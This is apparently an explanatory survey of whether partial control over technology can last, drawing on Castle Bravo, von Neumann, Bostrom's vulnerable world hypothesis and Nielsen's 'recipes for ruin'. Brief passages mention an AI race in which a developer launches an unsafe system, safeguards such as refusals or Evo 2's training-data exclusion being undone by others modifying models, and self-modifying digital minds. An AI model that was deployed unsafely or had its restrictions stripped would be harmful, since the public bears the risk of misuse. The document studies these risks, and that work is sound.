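# Whether a world with partial collective control over technological change is stable

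## What is claimed, and what the terms mean

Humanity controls some technologies and leaves others largely alone. Treaties limit nuclear weapons, regulators license medicines and aircraft, and scientists follow norms about which experiments to avoid, but no authority can steer technological change as a whole. Philosophers, physicists and, more recently, people who work on artificial intelligence have argued about whether a world with such partial control can last. Some think it cannot. They argue that technology grows more powerful and arrives faster, so a world that controls only part of it must eventually suffer a catastrophe, tighten its control or stop advancing. Others answer that partial control has worked so far and can improve, or that full control would be more dangerous.

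The Castle Bravo nuclear test illustrates the worry. On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to *66 years ago*, by Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the device, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (one megaton equals a million tons of TNT) and got 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the forecast at 5 to 6 megatons and the result at 1,000 times the power of the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Which Future?*, by the physicist Nielsen (2026), explains that the fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, and the designers expected only lithium-6 to contribute and lithium-7 to stay inert. Instead the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

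The Bravo designers' error added nine million tons to the explosion, which Nielsen puts at about 600 Hiroshimas. The same proportional error with a one-ton charge would add a ton and a half. In 1946, Nielsen adds, physicists had calculated whether a thermonuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and had correctly concluded that it would not.

Bravo is an awkward example in one respect, because a lack of control did not cause it. A single government ran the whole test, and a world authority working from the same physics would presumably have made the same mistake about lithium. Public outcry contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but the treaty came only in 1963, nine years after Bravo. The *response lag* is the time between the appearance of a danger and an effective institutional response to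 it. Much of what follows depends on whether such lags are short enough.

### Degrees of control

*Collective control* is humanity's ability to decide, through shared institutions, which technologies people develop, how fast and under what limits. Without any, every state, firm and individual builds whatever it can. With full control, some authority could reliably stop any of them. *Partial control* covers some technologies or actors but cannot reliably stop a determined state, firm or small group.

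Today's world has partial control over technology, and the degree of control varies from one technology to another. Nuclear weapons are among the better-controlled technologies. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 philosophy paper, Bostrom notes that only nine states have them, partly thanks to treaties and efforts against proliferation, and that no non-state group is known to have had one. Those efforts did not stop the nine states, and the test ban left underground explosions legal. Biological design software has much looser limits. Nielsen describes Evo 2, an AI model that the Arc Institute trained on the genomes of roughly 128,000 organisms. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes humans, animals and plants) out of the training data, and the resulting model is very bad at producing viruses that infect people. But they released the model and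 its training code openly, with a warning that further training might undo the precaution. Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that anyone with the right data could undo it quickly.

Bostrom calls the present arrangement the *semi-anarchic default condition* and gives it three features. First, states lack the surveillance and policing to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do what almost everyone strongly opposes. Second, the world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so would harm them badly. The condition is a little more specific than partial control because it describes people's motives as well as what institutions can do.

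Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless humanity has sufficiently left this condition. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

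### Two senses of "stable"

A world has *survival stability* if the yearly chance of catastrophe is low enough, or falls fast enough, that civilization probably lasts. It has *institutional stability* if the degree of collective control stays roughly the same, without collapsing or turning into full control.

Institutional stability and survival can each occur without the other. If treaties and laws stay about as strong as they are now for three centuries, but each year carries a modest chance of a war or accident that ends civilization, the world is institutionally stable until civilization ends, even though its chances of long-term survival are poor throughout. If states instead gradually hand authority over all dangerous research to a common body, and civilization then continues for ten thousand years without catastrophe, partial control was unstable but civilization survived.

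Much of the dispute confuses these two senses of stability. The fact that the nuclear treaties have held for decades is decent evidence about institutions but rather weak evidence about the chance of catastrophe next year. Conversely, an intolerably high yearly risk does not show that partial control will give way to anything else, because people can live with such a risk for a long time, until a catastrophe happens. A claim about stability in either sense also needs a time span. Hardly anyone would deny that today's institutions will look different in a million years, so that claim is uninformative.

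### The argument in four steps

Versions of the argument go back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s, and Bostrom's is the best-known recent one. The basic argument is as follows.

1. Technological progress raises the damage that one error or one hostile act can do.
2. Progress speeds up, which shortens the time in which anyone can correct a mistake.
3. Partial control leaves some actors unchecked, and it does not strengthen in step with the technology.
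4. The middle position therefore ends in catastrophe, in fuller control or in a halt to progress.

The evidence relevant to the claim about damage is the historical record of accidents, wars and epidemics, together with estimates of what present technology could do in the worst case and how many people could do it. In Nielsen's sketch of the trend, the great powers of 1900 could cause enormous destruction but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could have, by using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he thinks, bioengineering puts world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and he acknowledges that people with different expertise have very different intuitions about how vulnerable the world is. Improvements in defence would count against the claim. For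 example, as of 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including materials, codes and alarms that make a dropped match less likely to burn down a building without requiring the match itself to be safer.

The claim about speed compares how fast technology changes with how fast institutions respond. If both speeds double, the danger need not grow, so statistics on the pace of invention are weak evidence unless compared with response lags. Nielsen argues that the lags are the problem, because new threats often require coordinated responses across a whole society, and these move at the speed of institutional change. The nine years from Bravo to the test ban fit his argument, but one case can't establish a trend. Testing the claim would require a series of such lags long enough to show whether they are shrinking.

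Evidence about control includes who joins agreements, who breaks them, and whether rules tighten after a scare. Laboratory games can also provide evidence, since an experimenter can leave a few players outside an agreement and watch what the others do. The claim does not hold for every technology, since airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. Nielsen plausibly explains this by arguing that markets supply safety well when failure harms the customer immediately and visibly, and badly when harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on third parties, as with carbon dioxide. So a defender of the argument has to show that the most dangerous technologies will resemble asbestos more than aircraft. Nielsen expects this of advanced AI, because its harms will stay hidden in the models for a long time, will be hard to trace to any one company, and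 will come with benefits such as new medicines.

The conclusion does not strictly follow from the three claims before it without a further premise, that the yearly chance of catastrophe stays high or falls too slowly. Mathematical models address that premise. "Fuller control" is also ambiguous. If any strengthening counts, a somewhat better inspection regime would satisfy the conclusion, and most defenders of partial control would readily accept it. If only full control counts, the conclusion is much stronger and needs much better evidence. The list of endings may also be incomplete, since civilization might survive and keep inventing while competition leads it to a state that almost no one would have chosen, which some call an *evolutionary future*.

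An unstable world is not necessarily doomed. Two of the three endings in the argument are not catastrophes, although a badly run world authority could become one. Bostrom says explicitly that his hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed. He calls the world *stabilized* with respect to some danger if it leaves the semi-anarchic condition in a way that prevents that danger from causing a catastrophe. He also allows that some vulnerabilities may close on their own once a protective technology becomes affordable. People can also hold an unstable position by constant correction, as a cyclist does. Nielsen takes a similar view, that a civilization has to keep supplying itself with enough safety and that no single invention or treaty will provide it permanently.

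### What a constant risk adds up to

The *hazard rate* is the probability that catastrophe strikes in a given period, provided it has not struck before. If the yearly hazard rate is a constant $h$, civilization gets through one year with probability $1-h$, through two with probability $(1-h)^2$, and through $t$ years with probability

$$S(t) = (1-h)^t.$$

With a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004% (one in 23,000). The 1% is only a convenient figure, since nobody has measured the true rate.

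| Yearly hazard rate | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Years until the chance falls to one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

A tenfold cut in the hazard rate makes the expected time before catastrophe roughly ten times as long, but if the rate stays constant and above zero, the chance of survival still falls toward zero over time. The argument therefore does not depend on a single terrible invention, because a world can also fail by running a moderate risk for too many years. If the hazard rate instead keeps falling fast enough, the long-run chance of survival settles above zero. People who hope for this often describe the present as a *time of perils*, a limited period of unusually high existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects)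 after which the risk drops to a very low level.

The same formula shows that past survival is weak evidence of a low hazard rate. A world with a 1% yearly hazard rate from 1945 onward would have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026 unharmed. Eighty-one years of survival are therefore compatible both with that rate, which would almost certainly end civilization within a thousand years, and with a rate a hundred times lower.

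### How common the argument is

Debates about AI provide some rough numbers. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, December 2025, revised September 2026) used several language models to extract lines of reasoning from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show popular with AI researchers and executives. The first version covered 463 episodes. In the revised catalogue of reasons for expecting an existential catastrophe, the entry labelled "Runaway technology outpaces human control" comprises 11 lines of reasoning from 10 speakers, in a debate with 106 pessimistic conclusions overall. Only one pessimistic reason was more frequent, the fear that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals eliminates humanity (14 lines, 12 speakers).

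The entry matches the first three steps fairly closely. In it, technological capability, in biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI, grows faster than wisdom and oversight. Powerful tools reach people who lack the motives or the competence to use them safely. Accidents and abuse become more likely, and civilization may collapse. The entry does not cover partial control or the choice between fuller control and a halt. A smaller entry, with four lines of reasoning from three speakers, contains almost exactly the lesson of Castle Bravo, that the more capable a system is, the more damage it does when it fails.

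One podcast is a narrow sample, about 88% of its guests were men, and the coding is not very consistent. Differences over moral values were the root of about 1% of the disagreements about existential risk in the first version of the study and 11% in the revision, which had more conclusions to compare and a category for evaluative premises. The counts are better evidence that the argument circulates widely than of how widely, and they are not evidence for or against the argument itself.

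Truong and colleagues list six replies from optimists that defend something like partial control. In four, the optimists argue that human oversight can manage the risk, partly because societies already restrain other powerful agents with laws and safeguards. In the other two, they argue that developers will add controls as they go along. Ten further replies rest on the claim that no credible path to superintelligence is in sight.

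## Arguments that technological power outruns partial control

The oldest version of the argument starts from the size of the planet. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) wrote that technology now had to progress in an environment "both undersized and underorganized". He had worked on American nuclear weapons and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, and *Fortune* published his essay fifteen months after the Castle Bravo nuclear test. The essay already contains most of the reasoning found in later work, which added thought experiments and careful definitions.

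### Running out of room

In von Neumann's account, industry had room to expand from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth. People spread it over more and more territory and joined that territory into larger political units, and this expansion absorbed the tensions that new technology created. He thought people mostly used faster machines and communications to run larger operations in the same time, rather than to finish sooner, because human reaction times and habits fix how long most processes take. Political and economic units therefore grew. The size of the earth limited their growth, and by 1955 he believed they had nearly reached that limit.

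Von Neumann's clearest evidence came from war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to be safe as military units, and only Russia could take a major defeat without collapsing. Better aircraft and communications might by themselves have made Russia too small after 1945. Nuclear weapons also meant that even a minor invention could decide a war before the other side had worked out a countermeasure. Von Neumann wrote that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a nation the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

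Von Neumann argued that restricting only the worst technologies would not work in the long run, because technologies and the sciences behind them depend on one another so closely that only an end to all technological progress would hold back the dangerous ones. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes his remark that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". The nuclear reactor was a good example in 1955. Von Neumann expected it to supply cheap power, but for most of its fifteen-year history its builders had mainly wanted plutonium.

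The claim that technological power outruns partial control is too strong as a general rule. Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that governments ban leaded petrol and asbestos without banning the basic research behind them. States also phased out the chlorofluorocarbons that were damaging the ozone layer. In all three cases the harm came from a particular product that inspectors could look for. The claim is more convincing where the danger lies in knowledge, or where the same equipment has both beneficial and harmful uses, as a reactor does. Even there, partial control can achieve something, because plutonium is difficult and expensive to make.

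Von Neumann thought the only safeguard left was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made from day to day or year to year. He declined to give a recipe, because most first guesses about how technology will change society turn out to be wrong, and said only that people would need patience, flexibility and intelligence. He took some comfort from humanity's record of coming through similar tests. He did not call for a world authority or a halt to progress. His position is closer to a nervous defence of partial control than to the four-step argument that later writers built on the same worries.

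Much depends, however, on how reliably people make "correct" decisions. If one bad decision can end civilization, and people avoid such decisions in 99 years out of 100, the chance of surviving a century is 37%, the same as under a constant annual hazard rate of 1%. Von Neumann's advice is adequate only if most mistakes are recoverable or if people become much better at avoiding the fatal ones. The following decades did not settle the matter. He expected the crisis to grow far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980 and refused to say whether war would come. The superpowers' arsenals reached 70,000 warheads in 1986 and no nuclear war broke out, which is compatible with what he wrote.

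### A rocket in mid-air

It may be better to ask whether the present arrangement is on a sustainable trajectory than whether it can last. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses a rocket to distinguish a sustainable state from a sustainable trajectory. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time before wind and weather destroy it, and it can coast in space for a very long time. In mid-air, however, it is burning fuel that will soon run out. If it burns just enough to hover, it stays in place for longer but then crashes. It does better to burn fuel faster and escape the earth's gravity, even though this is less sustainable for the moment.

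Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. He thinks it should aim for a path with a high chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, even if some conditions along that path could not last. Hovering until the fuel runs out corresponds to a world whose institutions are stable but whose survival is not.

In Bostrom's analogy, space stands for *technological maturity*, meaning productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. He expects less danger at that stage for three reasons. Colonies beyond the earth would survive a disaster on one planet, few dangerous technologies would remain to discover, and superintelligent minds or advisers would foresee trouble better. All of these are conjectures, and the third assumes that the minds are trustworthy. He does not consider halting technological development a safe outcome either, because he classes a civilization that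 survives but never reaches maturity as the victim of an existential catastrophe, given everything it could have become. This is a value judgement that someone who cares mainly about the people alive today could reasonably reject.

The rocket comparison is a good argument against treating the present as stable, but it also makes the case for simply going faster look stronger than it is. An engineer knows where space is and how much fuel it takes to get there, whereas Bostrom admits that nobody knows how to minimize existential risk. He warns that the shortest path may not be the best one, and that a civilization might doom itself by acquiring certain technologies before it has enough insight and coordination.

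The same paper casts doubt on von Neumann's reliance on day-to-day decisions. People usually learn to be safe by seeing what goes wrong, limiting the damage and changing the rules, and that method fails when the disaster is one people can't recover from. But Bostrom concedes that few institutions can get their precautions right the first time. A clumsy attempt could make things worse, for instance if a government used speculative dangers to justify aggression or an oppressive security service.

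### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's 2013 paper contains an early version of the urn metaphor for which his later work is best known. He compares inventing to pulling balls out of a large urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck because nobody has been especially careful.

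In his main example, Bostrom changes one fact of history. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough.

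In Bostrom's thought experiment, a nuclear bomb can be made with materials such as glass and batteries. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why. If he and Albert Einstein had convinced President Roosevelt to close every university physics department, dismissed physicists would have wondered about the reason, some would have worked it out, and a few would have told others. Scientists abroad would have discovered it independently. After several cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, using informers, house searches and summary executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic version, societies fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until too little remains for anyone to build another bomb, and survivors face the same danger again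 when they relearn how to make glass.

The story doesn't require anyone to be unusually foolish. The real difference between that world and ours is a fact about fissile material that nobody chose. A calculation by Nielsen makes our luck look a bit larger. A kiloton of explosive yield contains a little over four trillion joules, and that much electricity would cost about $50,000 at five cents a kilowatt-hour. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money, so the energy was not the barrier.

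The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this example. It predicts devastation only if technological development continues and the world does not sufficiently leave the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom counts ideas, ideologies and ways of organizing people as technology, so a black ball need not be a device. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of humanity or a lasting loss of half of world output. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. In the Great Depression, world output fell by perhaps 15% and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the default condition becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it.

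The word "sufficiently" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If a future society survived the arrival of an easily made weapon with only modest reforms, a defender could reply that those reforms were sufficient. Bostrom's informal version makes a stronger claim because it refers to extraordinary and historically unprecedented policing or governance. That version would be wrong if ordinary regulation turned out to be enough.

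The philosopher and astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. He argues that invention is not random and that people can map the possibilities in advance. Bostrom partly agrees. He suggests that a ball's texture could give a clue to its colour, that elastic bands could pull related balls out together, and that a crowd of prospectors reaches into the urn rather than one careful hand. Ćirković's objection defeats any argument that endless drawing alone will eventually produce a black ball, because a civilization that could foresee a black ball might choose not to draw it.

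Scientific understanding can help people reach a danger as well as avoid it. Nielsen makes this point against a related argument, that if some terrible state of matter were easy to produce, chance would already have produced it. He replies that random events explore only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of molecules, while a person who understands the chemistry can search in the right place. Scientific understanding can also be badly wrong. Rutherford's was wrong on the very day Szilard improved on it, and Admiral William Leahy, an experienced weapons officer who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Even perfect understanding would protect only those who chose to act on it. Ćirković's objection therefore weakens the case that a black ball is inevitable, but it does not address the worry about actors whom nobody can restrain.

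### Four ways to be vulnerable

The easy bomb is one of four kinds of vulnerability that Bostrom describes, which need different remedies.

| Bostrom's example | How devastation comes about | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type 1) | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few want to | Extremely reliable preventive policing everywhere, plus global governance to bind states that refuse it |
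| "Safe first strike" (Type 2a) | Powerful states have strong reasons to do something devastating | Global governance able to bind great powers |
| "Worse global warming" (Type 2b) | A great many people each do slight damage that adds up | Global governance, usually with ordinary enforcement inside each state |
| "Surprising strangelets" (Type 0) | A well-meant use of technology has a hidden fatal flaw | Better risk assessment, and a way to hold back less cautious actors |

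The danger a weapon poses depends on both how easy it is to make and how destructive it is. Bostrom imagines a world where a team of five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities in that world would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend the year making a disease that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

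The arithmetic is simple. Suppose $n$ people are able to cause such a catastrophe, and each has an independent chance $p$ of doing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each capable person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk is about 0.1% with a thousand such people and 63% with a million, and the catastrophe is almost certain with ten million. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show why Bostrom worries more about the spread of a capability than about any change in human nature.

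Another critic, Brewer, objects that few people want mass destruction. This is surely true, but Bostrom assumes only that a few do. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city and could not be deterred by any punishment, which would mean over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Nobody has measured that share, and the true figure might be much lower. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so some groups are willing. Both failed to devastate civilization, which suggests that much of the protection has come from the difficulty of causing destruction on that scale.

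Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers would reduce the risk from weapons that are easy to make by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be. It might let one person kill a million people or a billion, so the number of attackers needed for devastation could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers reduces it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, that reduction would prevent devastation in roughly 5% to 10% of cases.

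Brewer's objection is strongest in the first years after a discovery, when only trained specialists can use it. The chance $p$ may be much lower among people who have spent a decade in laboratories than among the public, and employers can screen them. Bostrom allows that closer screening could significantly reduce the risk during this period. But once almost anyone can use the technique, most potential users will be outside the reach of screening, so it will offer little reassurance.

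The other dangers require only ordinary motives. In the safe-first-strike example, submarines are easy to track, one explosion disables weapons over a wide area, and nobody can detect a missile launch in time. The side that attacks first survives fairly well and the other does not, so two governments that both want peace may each decide to attack out of fear. Brewer's point does not apply here, because a government with excellent control over its own citizens might still be the danger itself. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance might help indirectly, for instance by making arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that it would make such conflicts worse. He mentions a possible real case, a race to build superintelligent AI in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or let a more reckless rival take the lead.

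In the warming example, Bostrom supposes that the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the world faced 15 or 20 degrees of warming by 2100 instead of about 3. No single driver or farmer could cause the disaster. He guesses that saving less than 1% of yearly income might be enough to tempt people into an action that devastates civilization if half the world does it. The main difficulty would be getting enough states to agree to cut emissions. Intensive surveillance would mostly be unnecessary, because emissions build up slowly and governments can punish polluters afterwards.

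In Bostrom's example, a physics experiment creates strangelets, hypothetical particles of "strange matter", and starts a process that converts the whole planet into strange matter. Physicists have analysed this and found the chance negligible, but an analysis may contain a mistake, as the one for Castle Bravo did. If a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster in those flawed cases is one in a thousand, then the possibility of a flaw contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

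This last case fits awkwardly into an argument about partial control, because Bostrom defines it so that even well-coordinated actors would go ahead, sincerely believing that the benefits outweighed the costs. A world authority could in principle wait for another ten years of study, but it would need a reason to. He distinguishes this from a version in which the Manhattan Project's scientists find a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and carry on anyway for fear that Germany will get the bomb first. Better coordination would help in that version, because rivalry leads the scientists to take the risk.

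### How much control, and how soon

To show what it might take to contain an easily made weapon, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings in real time, and officers at monitoring stations look into anything suspicious and send police or drones if necessary. He estimates that running this worldwide would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He argues that such a system, together with effective global governance, would stabilize most of the vulnerabilities he identifies. He acknowledges that both could serve a tyranny and does not say whether the world should build either.

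Bostrom's best argument is probably that waiting until a real black ball comes into view could leave too little time to respond. It addresses people who accept all of the above but would still prefer to wait.

 

Diplomats need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and put it into effect, and a single reluctant state can delay it for decades. During the Cold War everyone accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. The time between seeing a new danger and needing protection from it could be far shorter. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could misuse it. A surveillance system that takes years to build would then be ready too late.

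This supports the claim about speed even if invention is not accelerating, because a danger that spreads within days will outpace an institution that takes years to act. The argument applies only to dangers that arrive without much warning, and not all do. The Cold War also provides evidence for the opposing view. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, and strategists widely credit these, especially missile submarines, with reducing the temptation to strike first. Rival states developed this technology while pursuing their own security, without a world authority imposing it. The benefit may be temporary, since Bostrom notes that better sensors, drones and data processing now threaten to make some nuclear forces easier to find.

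Bostrom suggests some partial measures, including background checks in some biological laboratories, closer tracking of materials and equipment, and DNA synthesis by a few monitored companies in place of machines that anyone can buy. Such measures protect against particular dangers and may gain time. But he objects that they cover only some of the possible inventions, and that nobody can know beforehand whether the next one will be among them. This objection holds up well, because controls on scarce ingredients would do little to prevent someone from making a weapon out of common ones.

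### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen developed a similar idea, the *recipe for ruin*, largely before he read Bostrom's paper. Such a recipe is a simple, inexpensive set of instructions that an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen's candidates include cheap antimatter bombs and easily made pandemics, and he thinks people will probably discover a recipe for ruin one day if research continues under present institutions.

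He calls the opposite view the *Friendly World Hypothesis*. It holds that any set of capabilities is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He regards the two hypotheses as the ends of a continuum, and complains that many technology enthusiasts assume the world is at the friendly end without arguing for it.

Nielsen uses an imagined planet to show how a civilization could be in danger without suspecting it. The planet has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each thinly coated with oxide. Fire would be almost unknown there, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so someone with a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the whole surface alight. The inhabitants would be safe only until they learned enough chemistry to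 do this. Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of the science. The example shows that a recipe for ruin can exist without anyone knowing it, but it doesn't show that one exists on Earth.

He first thought that the laws of physics alone determined whether such recipes exist, but he now thinks it also depends on the surroundings and the order of inventions. A germ that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield comes first. A society can defend against these recipes, but others may be what he calls *dominant*, meaning extremely hard to defend against, no matter what else a society has invented. If someone found a cheap way to make a large black hole on the earth's surface, the only protection would be to suppress the research leading to it. He considers that example implausible, but takes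 more seriously the possibility of tiny self-replicating machines that spread as early life once did.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that broad progress supplies antidotes to the dangers it creates. Nielsen's own account of immunity and missile shields gives this some support, as do the submarines. A society that slowed all research might fail to develop a defence in time. However, a dominant recipe has no antidote, and an antidote to an ordinary one has to arrive in time and reach most of the people at risk. Markets may not supply it, for the same reasons that they were slow to deal with asbestos. The essay therefore has a good answer to the claim that progress must raise the overall danger, but it cannot rule out exceptions, and a single dominant recipe would be enough to cause catastrophe.

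The number of dominant recipes is therefore one of the main cruxes, and there is hardly any direct evidence about it. Nielsen thinks people mostly rely on intuitions from their training. Physicists and chemists have repeatedly seen simple rules produce astonishing effects, while economists have stronger intuitions about scarcity and adjustment. He suspects that this difference explains much of the disagreement about existential risk, and it would also explain why the arguments so rarely change anyone's mind.

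### Why superintelligent AI might bring them sooner

Nielsen defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can rapidly learn to perform far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. He expects it to greatly speed up science and technology, which would bring dangerous discoveries sooner as well as useful ones. In December 2024 he guessed, without much confidence, that such a system was most likely ten to thirty years away.

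The need to observe the world could limit how much AI speeds up science, since some experiments take years however clever the person who designs them. Nielsen accepts that bottlenecks will remain and new ones will appear, but he expects superintelligent AI to remove many of the present ones, for example by using robots to gather data faster and on a larger scale. His argument requires only a moderate acceleration, because any faster discovery leaves less time to respond if laws and treaties keep to their usual pace.

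Nielsen also argues that obedience would not solve the problem, because a perfectly obedient system would still give enormous power to its user, who might be a dictator or a doomsday cult. Much work on AI safety aims to make a system do what its developers intend, which in his view leaves the danger of misuse in place. A developer could reply that a well-designed system would refuse to help with a weapon. That reply works for systems whose owners maintain the restrictions, but less well if many groups can build or modify their own systems.

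Nielsen acknowledges that this is hard to prove. If a human can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. A very convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster it described, and those who know of a plausible route have good reason not to publish it. These points reasonably explain the lack of detailed scenarios, but they would apply equally well if no such routes existed, so the lack of detail is poor evidence either way.

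### Whether danger is really growing

The argument depends on technology in general becoming more dangerous, and the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that it is. Thought experiments about easy-to-make bombs show only that a dangerous technology is conceivable. Nielsen himself provides some of the best evidence for this objection. He notes that over the past four centuries, science and technology have greatly increased what individuals can do, while violence between people has gradually declined and most people have become much safer. Growing cooperation, shared norms and better institutions seem to have more than offset the increase in individual power.

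The best reply is that everyday life can become safer while the worst possible disaster becomes worse. Anders Behring Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, which was a horror for the country but no threat to humanity. Declining murder rates are a poor guide to how many people someone like him could kill with the tools of 2050. But this reply makes the claim about damage depend on rare events, where the evidence is thinnest. Hanson is right that nobody has demonstrated a steady rise in danger by argument alone. The reply supports only the weaker claim that a sharp rise is possible and that a long decline in ordinary violence would not rule it out.

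Nielsen writes that if superintelligent AI were not on the horizon, he would probably put his worries aside and leave them to future generations, because humanity has dealt surprisingly well with the problems that technology has created. His urgency comes more from a forecast about AI than from the historical record.

### From vulnerability to the end of partial control

The vulnerable world hypothesis, even if true, would not settle how long partial control could last. Bostrom says only that the dangerous capabilities will arrive "at some point", which could mean ten years or a thousand, and he gives no probability. Nielsen adds that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers every technology people might ever invent and every combination of technologies they might have. A cheap invention that destroyed the world would refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, but it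 would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

The more serious gap is that the argument may justify full control over only one field. If people one day discovered a cheap biological weapon against which no defence works, partial control over biology would fail. The world would then need something close to full control over biology, but not obviously over aircraft, medicines or bridges. To extend the argument to all technology, a defender needs von Neumann's premise that the sciences are too closely connected for anyone to restrain one part alone. Asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons are counterexamples to the general form of that premise. It may still be true of biology and AI, where the same knowledge and equipment serve so many purposes, and the case against partial control is strongest there.

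## Arguments about competition and world government

A dangerous arrangement can last a long time if nothing pushes people to abandon it. A critic who claims that partial control is institutionally unstable therefore needs to explain what would cause it to change, as well as why it is dangerous. Some writers expect competition between states and firms to erode existing controls. Others expect war to become so destructive that it drives states to form a single world state. Scholars in a long tradition of international relations argue that rivalry between states perpetuates itself, in which case today's patchwork of treaties could continue almost indefinitely.

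### How competition could wear controls away

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper by Assadi from the Center for the Governance of AI, uses the spread of farming as its main historical example. Farming produces more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could feed more people and tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were worse fed and suffered more disease than hunter-gatherers. Most people would probably have rejected the change, but Stone Age humanity had no way to decide together.

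Assadi calls an unchosen outcome of this kind an evolutionary future. The term does not imply that the outcome is good or bad. It excludes ordinary compromises, because an outcome the leading actors would have accepted as part of a bargain counts as chosen even if none of them is fully satisfied.

Such a future could become permanent if technology stopped changing, because the practices that win at that level of technology would stay dominant. Competition could also change what decision-makers want, so that anyone who later managed to stop it would already have the values it had produced. Assadi's example is digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. They would be under constant pressure to become better workers. In an extreme version he takes from Bostrom, they stop being conscious because consciousness does not help them compete. He admits all this is highly speculative.

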